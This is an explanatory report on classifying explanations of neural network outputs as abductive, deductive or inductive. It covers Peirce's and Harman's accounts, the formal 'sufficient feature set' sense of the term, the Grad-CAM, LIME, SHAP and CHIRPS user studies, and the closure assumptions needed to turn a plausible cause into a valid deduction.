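# Converting abductive explanations of neural network outputs into deductive or inductive form

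## What makes an explanation abductive, deductive or inductive?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic (billions of them in a large network) until the outputs fit a collection of examples. No programmer writes the resulting rule, and inspecting the numbers reveals little about why the network gave a particular photograph its label. The field of explainable AI tries to answer that question.

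Explanations of a neural network's output can be abductive, deductive or inductive. Highlighting the part of an image that seems to have decided its label gives an abductive explanation. Stating a rule that the image satisfies gives a deductive one, and showing similar images that received the same label gives an inductive one. People can often recast an abductive explanation as a deduction or an induction, but the new version needs extra premises, and the uncertainty of the original may move into them.

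Neural networks produce different kinds of output. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. It computes one number per label and predicts the label with the largest number. *Slice and Explain* (2026), a paper on logic-based explanation, encodes predictions this way. Other networks produce a quantity, a word or a choice of action. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses "decision" as the general term for all of these.

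Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that such questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q. His example is an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why a picture was labeled "spider" instead of "beetle", the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer fails if the user then asks why the label wasn't "octopus", since octopuses also have eight legs. The right answer to that question is that the program only classifies arthropods. Both questions are about the program rather than the animal, so even when a network wrongly labels a beetle "spider", there is still a correct account of why it produced that label.

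### Rule, case and result

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the scheme that sorts these answers by logical form. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), he divided an argument into three parts, which he illustrated with a bag of beans. The rule is a generalisation, the case is a fact about a particular instance, and the result is what someone observes of that instance.

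| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: this handful came from this bag. | Result: this handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from this bag. Result: this handful is white. | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. |
| Abduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: this handful is white. | Case: this handful came from this bag. |

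All three arguments use the same three sentences: a rule, a case and a result. In the deduction, the rule and the case are the premises and the result is the conclusion. Swapping the result with the rule gives the induction, and swapping it with the case gives the abduction, which Peirce still called "hypothesis" in 1878.

Only the deduction is valid, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The induction can fail because there may be black beans at the bottom of the bag, and the abduction can fail because the handful may have come from another bag. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* that abduction has the form of the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B".

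Peirce called hypothesis "a weak kind of argument" that often inclines our judgment only slightly. In one of his examples, he landed at a Turkish seaport and met a man on horseback, with four horsemen holding a canopy over him. He could think of no one but the provincial governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor. The inference was reasonable, but news of a visiting prince would have weakened it.

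Abductive and inductive inferences are both sensitive to new information in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) calls them ampliative because their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain. Suppose two friends fell out badly and someone then sees them jogging together. The observer would naturally conclude that they made up. If the observer then learns that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, that conclusion loses its support, although every original premise remains true. In contrast, adding a premise to a valid deduction can never make it invalid.

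Induction and abduction differ in their grounds. According to the same entry, an induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while an abduction appeals to how well the conclusion would explain the facts. (Philosophers dispute whether induction is at bottom a kind of abduction.)

Peirce and the encyclopedia classify inferences from rules with exceptions differently. If two thirds of the beans in a bag are white and someone draws one at random, Peirce counts it as a deduction that the bean is white with probability two thirds. The encyclopedia counts it as an induction to conclude that John is rich because he lives in Chelsea, where most people are rich. These classifications are compatible, because Peirce's conclusion includes the probability, while the conclusion about John omits it and so goes beyond what the premises support. A rule that holds for most images can therefore be used in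 a deduction, but only to conclude how probable the label is.

### Forming a hypothesis and choosing among hypotheses

Peirce's account of abduction changed over time. In his eighth Lowell Lecture, *MS 475-476* (1903), he described it as framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts. He also admitted that in an intermediate paper on probable inference he had been so preoccupied with induction that he forgot what was distinctive about abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out his later schema: someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. On this view, people first use abduction to come up with a theory, then deduction to derive testable consequences from it, and then induction to judge the theory by how many of those consequences hold.

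In 1958, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the inference in the schema cannot produce the hypothesis A, because A already appears in the second premise and the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. He also rejected reading the schema as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, since endlessly many hypotheses would make a given fact a matter of course.

Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation" (1965) concerns the choice among competing explanations. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Harman wrote that his term "corresponds approximately" to abduction and added a requirement that Peirce's schema lacks. Several hypotheses will usually explain the evidence, so a reasoner must be able to reject the rivals before inferring that the remaining one is true. For example, wet grass in New England suggests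 rain, but in Arizona at the height of the dry season a sprinkler is the better explanation, especially if the street is dry.

Harman gave only brief guidance on how to rank hypotheses. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter in a book on scientific reasoning, quotes his criteria: which hypothesis is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more and which is less ad hoc. It notes that he neither defined nor weighted these criteria. The chapter also distinguishes abduction from *warranted* abduction. People often infer a cause without considering any alternative, as Peirce did in his story of the governor, and Harman's demand that they compare alternatives concerns whether the inference is warranted. Even a careful comparison covers only the candidates that somebody thought of, so the winner may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot".

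Harman's sense of abduction is the relevant one for neural networks. In the rest of this report, an "abductive explanation" is an inference to the most plausible cause of an output.

### Three displays for an image labelled 7

Suppose a network labels an image of a handwritten digit 7 and a user wants to know why. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues applied Peirce's scheme to the displays that existing methods would give this user. They call the case the "cause" and the result the "effect".

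The abductive display is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image credited with producing the label. The label is the result. Cau and colleagues treat the highlighting as the rule because it gives the user an intuition of which weights the network relies on. The user then has to infer the case by judging which marked strokes mattered most.

The inductive display consists of other images, similar to this one, that the network also recognised as 7. The examples provide the case and the label is again the result. The rule connecting them is not shown, so the user has to work out which shared properties lead to the label.

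The deductive display shows the user named features of the digit (the case) and how those features contribute to the answer (the rule). The label follows from the two. Cau and colleagues remark that the user only has to decide whether to trust the explanation. That decision matters because an argument can be valid and still explain nothing about the network if its rule is false.

A part of the argument is called explicit when the interface displays it and implicit when the user supplies it from their own mental model. The same division applies to text. When a network classifies a review as negative, for example, the interface may highlight words, show a similar review, or state how particular words lead to that classification.

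Their treatment of the saliency map is open to question, because a highlighted stroke is a fact about this image and could equally be taken as a proposed case. The missing part would then be the rule, which would state what about such strokes yields a 7. The map contains neither a stated case nor a stated rule, so it can't show which reading is right. On either reading, the user supplies the missing part, which nobody has checked.

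All three displays show the label, so no user is deducing something unknown. Covering the label would test the deductive display better, because someone with the rule and the features could work out the label, while someone with only a highlighted stroke would have to guess.

### The formal sense of "abductive explanation"

One branch of explainable AI uses the same phrase for something close to the opposite of a plausible guess. In formal explainability, which applies mathematical logic to classifiers, an "abductive explanation" is a set of input features that guarantees the output. *Slice and Explain* gives a typical definition. Let a network N give the label c to an input with feature values v₁, …, vₙ, and let each feature have a range of possible values. A set X of features qualifies if

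N(x) = c for every input x within those ranges that has xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in X,

and if no smaller set contained in X has the same property. The features outside X may take any values in their ranges, and the label stays put.

Definitions in this literature differ on whether an explanation may contain superfluous features and on the input domain, the range of inputs over which its guarantee holds. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls a set "weak" if it guarantees the output but may contain superfluous features, and uses the unqualified name only for sets from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. *FAME* (2026) further distinguishes a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any one feature is removed, from a minimum set, which has the fewest features of all. *Slice and Explain* lets the features outside the set take any value in their ranges.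 *FAME* considers only a region around the given input, so its guarantee may not hold outside that region.

This use of "abductive" dates to 2018, according to *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). The first work concerned prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee a logical formula is true. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva then framed the task as abduction in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) and extended it to many more kinds of classifier. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists names other authors use for the same explanations, including "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason".

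The term "abductive" follows the definition current in artificial intelligence, which Kakas gives in *Abduction*: given a theory T and an observation O, find a hypothesis H that is consistent with T and that together with T logically entails O. Kakas also restricts H to a class of statements chosen in advance, since otherwise an observation could explain itself. For a classifier, T describes the network, O is the label, and H consists of statements such as "feature 3 has the value 0.8". The search runs from the result back to a case, as in Peirce's abduction.

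However, this kind of explanation lacks the uncertainty of ordinary abduction. A doctor who abduces an infection from a fever is guessing at something unobserved, while the feature values in H come from an input that has already been observed. The method proves that these values force the label. To keep the two senses apart, "sufficient feature set" below means any set of features that guarantees the output, minimal or not, and "abductive explanation" means an inferred plausible cause.

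### A network with three inputs

A very small network makes the difference easy to check by hand. It has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs "yes" when max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) > 0.5. If each input is 0 or 1, there are eight cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
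| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |

The network outputs yes exactly when at least two inputs are 1.

Given the rule that the output is yes whenever x₁ and x₂ are both 1, it follows by deduction that the input (1, 1, 0) produces a yes. Someone who knows the rule and hears only that the answer was yes might infer by abduction that x₁ and x₂ were both 1. That guess is right for two of the four inputs that produce a yes. Someone who doesn't know the rule might see (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both produce a yes and conclude by induction that x₁ = 1 is always enough, but (1, 0, 0) produces a no.

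For the input (1, 1, 0), the features x₁ and x₂ form a sufficient feature set because the output is yes whenever both are 1, whatever the value of x₃. The set is also minimal, because the output can be no if either feature is also allowed to vary. For the input (1, 1, 1), any two of the three features are sufficient, and each pair has its own proof. An abductive explanation that names x₁ and x₂ as the cause has selected one of three pairs, and the network's arithmetic gives no reason for that choice because it treats all three features alike.

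## How have abductive explanations been recast in practice?

In *Considerations for Applying Logical Reasoning to Explain Neural Network Outputs*, Cau, Spano and Tintarev (2020) illustrated how to convert an abductive explanation of a neural network's output into inductive and deductive form, aiming to identify what such conversions need. They also observed that user tests comparing explanation techniques use abduction by default, although their designers don't intend this.

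Cau and colleagues later described how researchers compare a new technique with established ones by having users pick the best explanation. However, a user who picks the clearest saliency map has compared displays rather than possible causes of the label. In the 2020 paper, Cau and colleagues discussed whether abduction became the default because it balances the difficulty of generating explanations against their effectiveness. Deductive explanations can be harder to generate. Grad-CAM, a common way to make saliency maps, works on a trained network without changes, while the deductive explanations of digits described below required a separately trained sentence generator.

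Two user studies from 2023 show in detail how researchers build abductive, deductive and inductive explanations, because each study needed all three. One covered handwritten digits and online reviews. The other, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, covered stock trading. Its predictions came from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, rather than a neural network.

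| Task | Abductive display | Inductive display | Deductive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Grad-CAM heatmap | three similar images | generated sentence about the digit's shape |
| Reviews | words highlighted by LIME | three similar reviews | LIME's word weights, listed by class |
| Stocks | table cells coloured by SHAP | three similar trading days | CHIRPS rule |

Displays in the same row can be related in two ways. A conversion keeps the content of the original explanation and adds the missing part of its argument. A replacement is a new explanation produced by another method, and it may share nothing with the original except the label. Readers can tell them apart by checking whether both versions explain the same output of the same model, and whether the added part comes from the model or from the designer. If no one can measure a mismatch between the new version and the model, an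 error in the added part will go unnoticed.

### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP assign credit

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image with many small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, begin by measuring how much each map matters for a chosen class. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of map k at position (i, j), let y be the network's score for the class, and let Z be the number of positions. The weight of map k is

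αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

Each derivative is the rate at which the class score rises as that one value rises, and αₖ is the average of these rates over the map. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want only the regions that raise the score for this class. Regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. The map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for two widely used image networks. In one example, it locates a cat well but doesn't show why the network labeled it "tiger cat".

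LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. For a review, the program deletes words at random, records the network's output for each altered text and fits a linear formula to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ.

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j is still in the text and 0 if it is gone. The program chooses the numbers φ to minimise

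Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the network's output for the altered text and π(z) gives more weight to texts that are closer to the original. The credit for word j is the coefficient φⱼ. Because the formula depends on which altered texts the program happened to generate, small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations of the same input, as *NeuroRule* (2026) points out.

SHAP also assigns one number to each feature, but it derives these numbers from game theory. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and proved that, within a broad class of ways to assign credit, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. Suppose someone knows the model but none of the input's feature values. Their best estimate of the output is its average. They then learn the values one at a time, and each new value shifts the expected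 output up or down. The shift depends on the order, so SHAP assigns each feature its average shift over all possible orders. These numbers add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, so *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) uses a version that samples some of the orders.

The three-input network shows how far LIME and SHAP can differ on one output. Take the input (1, 1, 0), for which max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) equals 1. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average of this score is 0.625. Learning first that x₁ = 1 raises the expected score from 0.625 to 1, while learning it last raises the score from 0.5 to 1. Averaged over all orders, x₁ and x₂ each get about +0.42 and x₃ gets about −0.46. A linear formula in the style of LIME, fitted to all eight inputs with equal weight, is

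g = −0.5 + 0.75x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.75x₃.

SHAP gives x₃ a negative value, while the linear formula gives it the same positive weight as the other inputs. Both are correct. The SHAP value is negative because x₃ is 0 here, below its average, while the coefficient of 0.75 describes how the output would change if x₃ went up. A designer who wants to turn "the credit for x₃" into a premise of an argument must first decide which of these facts the premise should state.

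The formula exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least two inputs are 1, so it reproduces all eight of the network's answers. The three weights alone do not, because without the −0.5 a single 1 would give 0.75, which means "yes", but the network answers "no".

### Digits

Cau and colleagues trained a reduced version of AlexNet, an image network, on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network labelled about 99% of 10,000 test images correctly. For the abductive display, they applied Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and coloured the result from blue (little support for the label) to red (strong support).

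In one study, researchers used the network's weights to calculate how much each of its internal features contributed to its output for every image, and then treated images with similar contributions as similar. To test how faithfully this measure reflected the network, they used it in a second classifier, which labels each image according to its nearest neighbours. The second classifier agreed with the network on every test image.

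However, the search does not use the heatmap. Suppose that Grad-CAM highlights the crossbar of a handwritten 7. The three nearest neighbours could all be 7s without a crossbar, because the search compares whole sets of contributions rather than the highlighted region. A user would then generalise from a similarity unrelated to the cause shown in the heatmap. The neighbours therefore replace the heatmap explanation, though they are closely connected to the network. Also, even if the two classifiers agree on every label, they may not reach those labels in the same way.

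The sentences depend much more on the designers. Cau and colleagues wrote three captions for each digit. Those for 0 included "it has a ring-like shape" and "it has a round shape". They trained a sentence generator on training images paired with these captions, using the network's contributions as the description of each image. For an image of a 1, the generator produced "it is represented as a straight line".

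The network's internal features thus influence which caption appears, but every description in the captions came from the researchers' knowledge of digits. The generated captions agreed with the network in 99.95% of cases. This shows only that the captions fit the network's labels, and "it has a round shape" fits nearly every zero whether or not the network relies on roundness. A test of the caption as an explanation could flatten one side of a zero and check whether the network's score falls. The caption is also a replacement, because its content comes from the researchers and not from the heatmap.

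The study also never showed more than one explanation style for the same output. Cau and colleagues selected 24 images and assigned eight to each style, and they did the same with the reviews. The methods could have produced all three explanations for one input, but comparing styles in this study also means comparing different inputs.

### Reviews

For the text task, a network classified Yelp reviews as good, average or bad, with about 78% accuracy. Cau and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 altered versions of each review and kept ten words per class. The abductive display highlights the predicted class's ten words in the review, with more opaque backgrounds for larger weights. The deductive display lists ten words for each of the three classes, with each word's weight for or against that class.

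For any given review, the highlights and the list for the predicted class show the same LIME weights, which is true of no other pair of displays in the two studies. The deductive display adds exact numbers and the weights for the other two classes, but these also come from the network's responses to altered reviews, not from the researchers. Anyone can measure how much LIME's formula differs from the network by comparing the two on further altered versions of the review.

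This is a modest conversion. To deduce a label from the list, a reader would have to add up the weights for each class and pick the class with the largest total, but the ten words are only part of the sum. The baseline φ₀ can change the answer, as the −0.5 can in the three-input example, and so can the words left off the list. Even the complete sum would give the output of LIME's formula, which may differ from the network's.

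The similar reviews came from the same kind of search as the similar digits and again reached 100% agreement with the network. To spare participants effort, Cau and colleagues cut these reviews off after 50 words, which weakens them as examples. If a long review resembled the original because of a phrase near its end, participants didn't see that phrase.

### Stocks

The stock study used a separate random forest of 300 trees for each of four companies. Each forest used five indicators, including the stock's volatility and the tone of economic news, to predict whether the price would fall over the next seven days. Each was right about 71% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned explanation styles to predictions for each participant, so the same prediction could appear with any of the three styles. This is closer to converting an explanation than the design used for digits and reviews,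 where each style had its own inputs.

The abductive display shows the indicators in a table row, and SHAP determines the background colour of each cell. Red marks a contribution towards a price increase, blue marks a contribution towards a decrease, and stronger colours mark larger contributions.

The deductive display comes from CHIRPS, short for Collection of High Importance Random Path Snippets. Each tree in a random forest sorts an instance through a series of threshold tests, such as whether volatility is above a certain value. CHIRPS collects the paths from the trees that voted for the winning answer, finds the tests that recur most often and joins them into one "if … then" rule. It looks for a rule whose conditions many instances satisfy (high coverage) and where most of those instances get the stated prediction (high precision). A column headed "Contrast" shows how much precision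 the rule would lose without each condition. No other display in the two studies showed users how much each part of its rule mattered to the rule's reliability.

The CHIRPS rule and the coloured table explain the same prediction of the same model, and the rule's conditions come from the forest. The rule still replaces the table, because CHIRPS doesn't use the SHAP values. It may therefore omit a strongly coloured indicator or depend on one with hardly any colour. Cau and colleagues acknowledge that CHIRPS gives a single set of rules, and that methods which extract several sets or pursue other goals might have led to different results. The approach also doesn't work directly on neural networks, because they have no branching paths to collect.

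The similar trading days have the weakest connection to the model. They came from a nearest-neighbour search inside MACEst, a program used to estimate the confidence of each prediction. Cau and colleagues state that this search "has no binding with the prediction model". Each example shows the date, the price, the indicator values and the forest's prediction for that day, so the forest determined the examples' labels but not which examples were chosen. Two days with almost the same indicator values can fall on opposite sides of a threshold that decides the forest's prediction. Days that differ widely on an indicator the forest rarely uses may still get the same prediction. As in the digit study, one could check how often the neighbours' majority label matches the forest's prediction.

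### Rules built from the original explanation

A designer can build a rule from the attributions themselves. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) does this for classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as a heart trace. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP give each time step a number. PHAR turns these numbers into conditions on continuous stretches of the series and joins the conditions into a rule. The rule uses stretches that the attribution method credited, so it keeps the content of the original explanation. A designer can also score the rule against the classifier.

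For a single time series, PHAR produced one rule from LIME and another from SHAP. The two methods emphasised different phases of the series, but their rules scored equally well. PHAR chose the LIME rule only because LIME came earlier in its fixed order for breaking ties. The scores gave no reason to prefer either explanation of the label, and a user who saw only the chosen rule would not know that another had scored equally well.

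Some conversions need information about other inputs. SHAP and LIME explain one observation at a time, so their attributions alone do not determine what the model would do with a different input. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) therefore adds a modelling step that is part of neither method. It collects attributions for many training observations, groups them by the value of a feature and averages them within each group. This gives a curve for each feature, and the curves can be used to predict outputs for new inputs. But each curve averages over observations that may differ in every other respect, so its value at the original input can differ from the attribution that SHAP or LIME gave there.

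It is also possible to search for a rule directly, without any attributions. Anchors, a method covered in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), looks for a condition A that holds for the input x and satisfies

P(f(x′) = f(x) given that A holds for x′) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x′ is a randomly altered input and δ is the tolerated error rate. The rule explains the output f(x), and its error is measurable. If it takes the place of a saliency map, however, it is a replacement, because nothing in the search requires A to mention the parts that the map highlighted.

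Replacement can also extend to the model itself. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) presents "translated" rules for medical data in the form of decision trees, whose features and thresholds were chosen using a neural network's internal representation. The researchers trained the trees independently and tested them separately on held-out data. They state that the trees are not approximations of the network. A high score therefore shows that the trees classify patients well, which may be all that a clinic needs, but not that they explain the network. If a tree correctly classifies a patient whom the network misclassified, its rule cannot explain the network's mistake.

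## What must be added to turn a plausible cause into a valid deduction?

The definition of abduction current in artificial intelligence relies on deduction, so it makes clear what a conversion has to add. In symbols, a hypothesis H explains an observation O, given a theory T, if

T ∪ H ⊨ O, and T ∪ H is consistent.

Here T ∪ H is the theory with the hypothesis added, and ⊨ means "guarantees the truth of". The definition requires T ∪ H to be consistent because a contradiction entails every statement. Without that requirement, a hypothesis that contradicted the theory would count as an explanation for anything.

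Kakas adds that H must respect general facts about the domain, which he calls integrity constraints. In his example, a program has learned that a father is a male parent and has a record that Kathy is Ellen's parent. Assuming that Kathy is male would explain the false statement that Kathy is Ellen's father. But the program also has a record that Kathy is female, so the constraint that nobody is both male and female rules out this assumption. Kurt Konolige, in O'Rorke's *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction* (1990), also requires H to be minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary causes.

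In the three-input network, T is the network's formula together with the fact that each input is 0 or 1. O is the output yes, and H could be "x₁ and x₂ are on". That H meets all these conditions, but so does "x₁ and x₃ are on".

The guarantee holds only from H to O. Inferring H from O affirms the consequent, as abduction does in general. The input (1, 0, 1) is a counterexample because the theory is true and the output is yes, but x₂ is off.

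Even the guarantee from H to O is a strong demand, because most everyday causes have exceptions. Turning on a sprinkler normally wets the lawn, but the sprinkler may be broken. Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, therefore relax the definition so that an explanation only has to give someone enough reason to believe the observation. The lecture slides *Model-based Reasoning* keep the strict definition and add a placeholder α to the rule:

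C ∧ α → E.

C is the cause, E is the effect, ∧ means "and", and α stands for whatever else has to be true for the cause to work. A designer could write "if the image has a crossbar, and α, then the label is 7" in the same way. The deduction is then valid, but the user can't tell whether α holds for this image, so all the doubt about whether crossbars lead to a 7 remains as doubt about α.

### The output, the cause and the difference

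Suppose someone explains a network's "yes" output by citing the inputs x₁ and x₂. A deductive version of this explanation could try to prove that the output was yes, that x₁ and x₂ were on, or that one of them made the difference.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs | In the three-input network |
|---|---|---|
| The output was yes. | x₁ and x₂ are on; whenever both are on, the output is yes. | Always holds |
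| x₁ and x₂ were on. | The output was yes; a complete list of the ways to get a yes; facts that exclude the other ways. | True of two of the four inputs that give a yes |
| x₁ made the difference. | The actual input; what x₁ would have been instead; what happens to the other inputs; the output in that case. | True for (1, 1, 0), false for (1, 1, 1) |

The output is the easiest conclusion to derive. The argument stays valid even if the network could produce the same output in other ways, so there is no need to list them. But the user already knows the output, and the argument omits the most interesting part of the original explanation, that these features rather than others were responsible.

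The cause is harder to derive because we have to reason from the output back to the input. If all eight inputs are equally likely and we know only that the output was yes, the probability that x₁ and x₂ were both on is 2/4. Learning that x₃ was off raises it to 1, and learning that x₃ was on lowers it to 1/3. The starting probabilities matter too. If x₃ is on 90% of the time and the other two inputs are on half the time, the probability given only a yes falls to about 36%.

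A user who can see the whole image doesn't need to infer which strokes it contains. That user needs the backward argument only for things the image doesn't show, such as whether some part of the network responded to the crossbar.

A claim that a feature made the difference is about what the network would have output for an input it didn't receive. For (1, 1, 0), turning off either x₁ or x₂ changes the output to no, so each made a difference. Turning x₃ on leaves the output at yes, so x₃ made no difference. For (1, 1, 1), turning off any single input leaves two on, and the output is still yes. No single input made the difference, although turning off any two would have changed the output. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A deduction of the output from x₁ and x₂ is still sound here, so a proof that some features guarantee an output doesn't show that the output depended on each of them.

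Whether x₁ made a difference also depends on what counts as the output. At (1, 1, 1), turning x₁ off lowers the score from 2 to 1, but the answer remains yes. Grad-CAM calculates its heatmaps from rates of change in a class score. Concluding from a heatmap that a stroke decided the label therefore requires the further premise that, without the stroke, the score would have fallen far enough for another label to win. It also requires defining "without the stroke". Painting the stroke the colour of the background and replacing it with a different stroke give the network different inputs, and the label may change in only one case.

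### Listing every possible cause

The backward deduction becomes valid with a closure assumption, the premise that the listed possible causes of a result are all there are. If H₁, …, Hₙ are the listed causes of O, the assumption is

O → H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ … ∨ Hₙ,

where ∨ means "or". The theory already contains the rules that lead from each cause to O. Together with the closure assumption, they make O equivalent to "at least one of the listed causes is present". The computer scientist Keith Clark described a mechanical way to make this change in 1978. His method, called Clark's completion, gathers all the rules that lead to a given statement and replaces their "if" with "if and only if".

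Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso (1991), in *On the Relationship between Abduction and Deduction*, proved that for a large class of theories, abduction gives the same explanations as deduction from the completed theory. Their contribution to O'Rorke's volume includes an example about wet grass. Rain wets both the grass and the road, a sprinkler wets only the grass, and wet grass is cold and shiny. Someone observes that the grass is cold and shiny and that the road is dry. The deduction has four steps:

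1. In the completed theory, grass is cold and shiny only if it is wet, so the grass is wet.
2. Grass is wet only if it rained or the sprinkler was on, so one of these happened.
3. Rain always wets the road and the road is dry, so it did not rain.
4. Therefore the sprinkler was on.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on closure. Step 3 needs only an ordinary rule from cause to effect, but one without exceptions. Poole, in *Representing Diagnosis Knowledge*, separates causes that always produce a symptom from causes that sometimes do, because a missing symptom rules out a cause only if that cause always produces it. If rain sometimes left the road dry, the argument would stop at "rain or the sprinkler".

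The three-input network works in the same way. Its complete list is

yes ↔ (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

A yes alone proves only that at least one of the pairs is on. This statement joins all the explanations with "or", and Konolige calls such a statement a cautious explanation. Adding that x₃ is off rules out two of the pairs, which proves that x₁ and x₂ are on.

Now suppose the list omits the pair x₂ and x₃. Both remaining pairs contain x₁, so with the shorter list we can prove from a yes that x₁ was on. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false for the input (0, 1, 1). Without the closure assumption, we could have inferred from a yes that x₁ was on with probability 3/4, which is correct. With the faulty list, we instead conclude that x₁ was certainly on, and we are wrong in one case out of four.

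Completion can produce strange results. In a small medical model in *Model-based Reasoning*, flu causes fever and fever causes thirst. The model lists no other cause of either, so after completion, anyone who is thirsty must have the flu. This includes a patient who also has muscle pain, though the pain itself could come from flu or sport, the two causes listed for it. The model is meant only to illustrate the method, but it shows that a shorter list of causes gives firmer conclusions, whether or not the list is correct.

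Console and colleagues add an unknown cause to lists that are known to be incomplete. Poole does the same with an entry that means "the symptom occurred for another reason". In the wet-grass example, the conclusion then becomes "it did not rain, and either the sprinkler was on or something unknown wet the grass". This is safer but less informative. To conclude that the sprinkler was on, someone has to argue that the unknown cause is unlikely, which is the kind of judgement the conversion was supposed to replace.

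To reach a single cause, Konolige's method closes the list of causes and also assumes that as many of them as possible are absent while the rest still account for the observation. *Abduction Vs. Closure In Causal Theories* (Konolige, 1992) showed that closure combined with this minimisation is strictly stronger than abduction but requires full knowledge of causation in the domain. For example, closure allows someone to conclude that an effect is absent when none of its listed causes is present, but abduction does not. Konolige had warned two years earlier that the method forces incorrect conclusions where people lack reliable knowledge of the causes.

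Minimisation can go wrong even when the list is complete. In the three-input network, it leads from a yes to the conclusion that exactly two inputs were on, which is false for (1, 1, 1). It also doesn't determine which two. An example by Peter Jackson in O'Rorke's volume has the same problem. A car won't start and its radio is dead. A flat battery would explain both facts, but so would a disconnected radio together with an empty fuel tank. Both explanations are minimal, since neither contains an unnecessary cause. Most people would choose the battery because it is a single fault, but Jackson's theory doesn't entail that single faults are more likely than double ones.

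Closure is easy to check for a network with eight possible inputs, because someone can try them all. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, which is too many to try, so a complete list of the ways to get a 7 would have to come from a proof about the network's weights. A saliency map can't supply the list, because it covers only one image.

### A premise about reasonable belief

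The philosopher Alan Musgrave proposed a way to make inference to the best explanation valid without listing every possible cause. His aim was to defend scientific realism, which Musgrave, in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, describes as the view that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. Realists argue that the truth of scientific theories is the best explanation of their success. In outline, Musgrave's version of such an argument is:

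1. It is reasonable to believe the best explanation of any fact.
2. F is a fact.
3. H explains F.
4. No available rival explains F as well as H does.
5. Therefore, it is reasonable to believe H.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion can be true even if H is false, because a false belief can be reasonable. Critics object that this makes the conclusion too weak to support realism, since an opponent of realism can grant that belief in electrons is not irrational. Explanations of a network have the same weakness. A doctor who wants to know whether a network relied on a tumour or on a mark left by the scanner learns only that it is reasonable to believe the network relied on the tumour.

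Premise 4 concerns only available rivals, so its truth can depend on which explanations the user happens to think of, and a user who thinks of fewer can reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose one user hears that the three-input network gave a yes and considers all three pairs. The pairs explain the yes equally well, so premise 4 is false for each of them and the argument supports none. Another user has thought only of x₁ and x₂ and knows of no rival. Premise 4 is then true, and the argument makes it reasonable for this user to believe that x₁ and x₂ were on, although the probability is still 2/4.

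Bas van Fraassen's objection from 1989, that the winner may be only the best of a bad lot, applies to exactly this situation. He argued that believing a hypothesis involves at least considering it more likely true than false. A hypothesis from a given list can't be more likely than the list is to contain the truth:

P(H is true) = P(H is true, given that the list contains the truth) × P(the list contains the truth).

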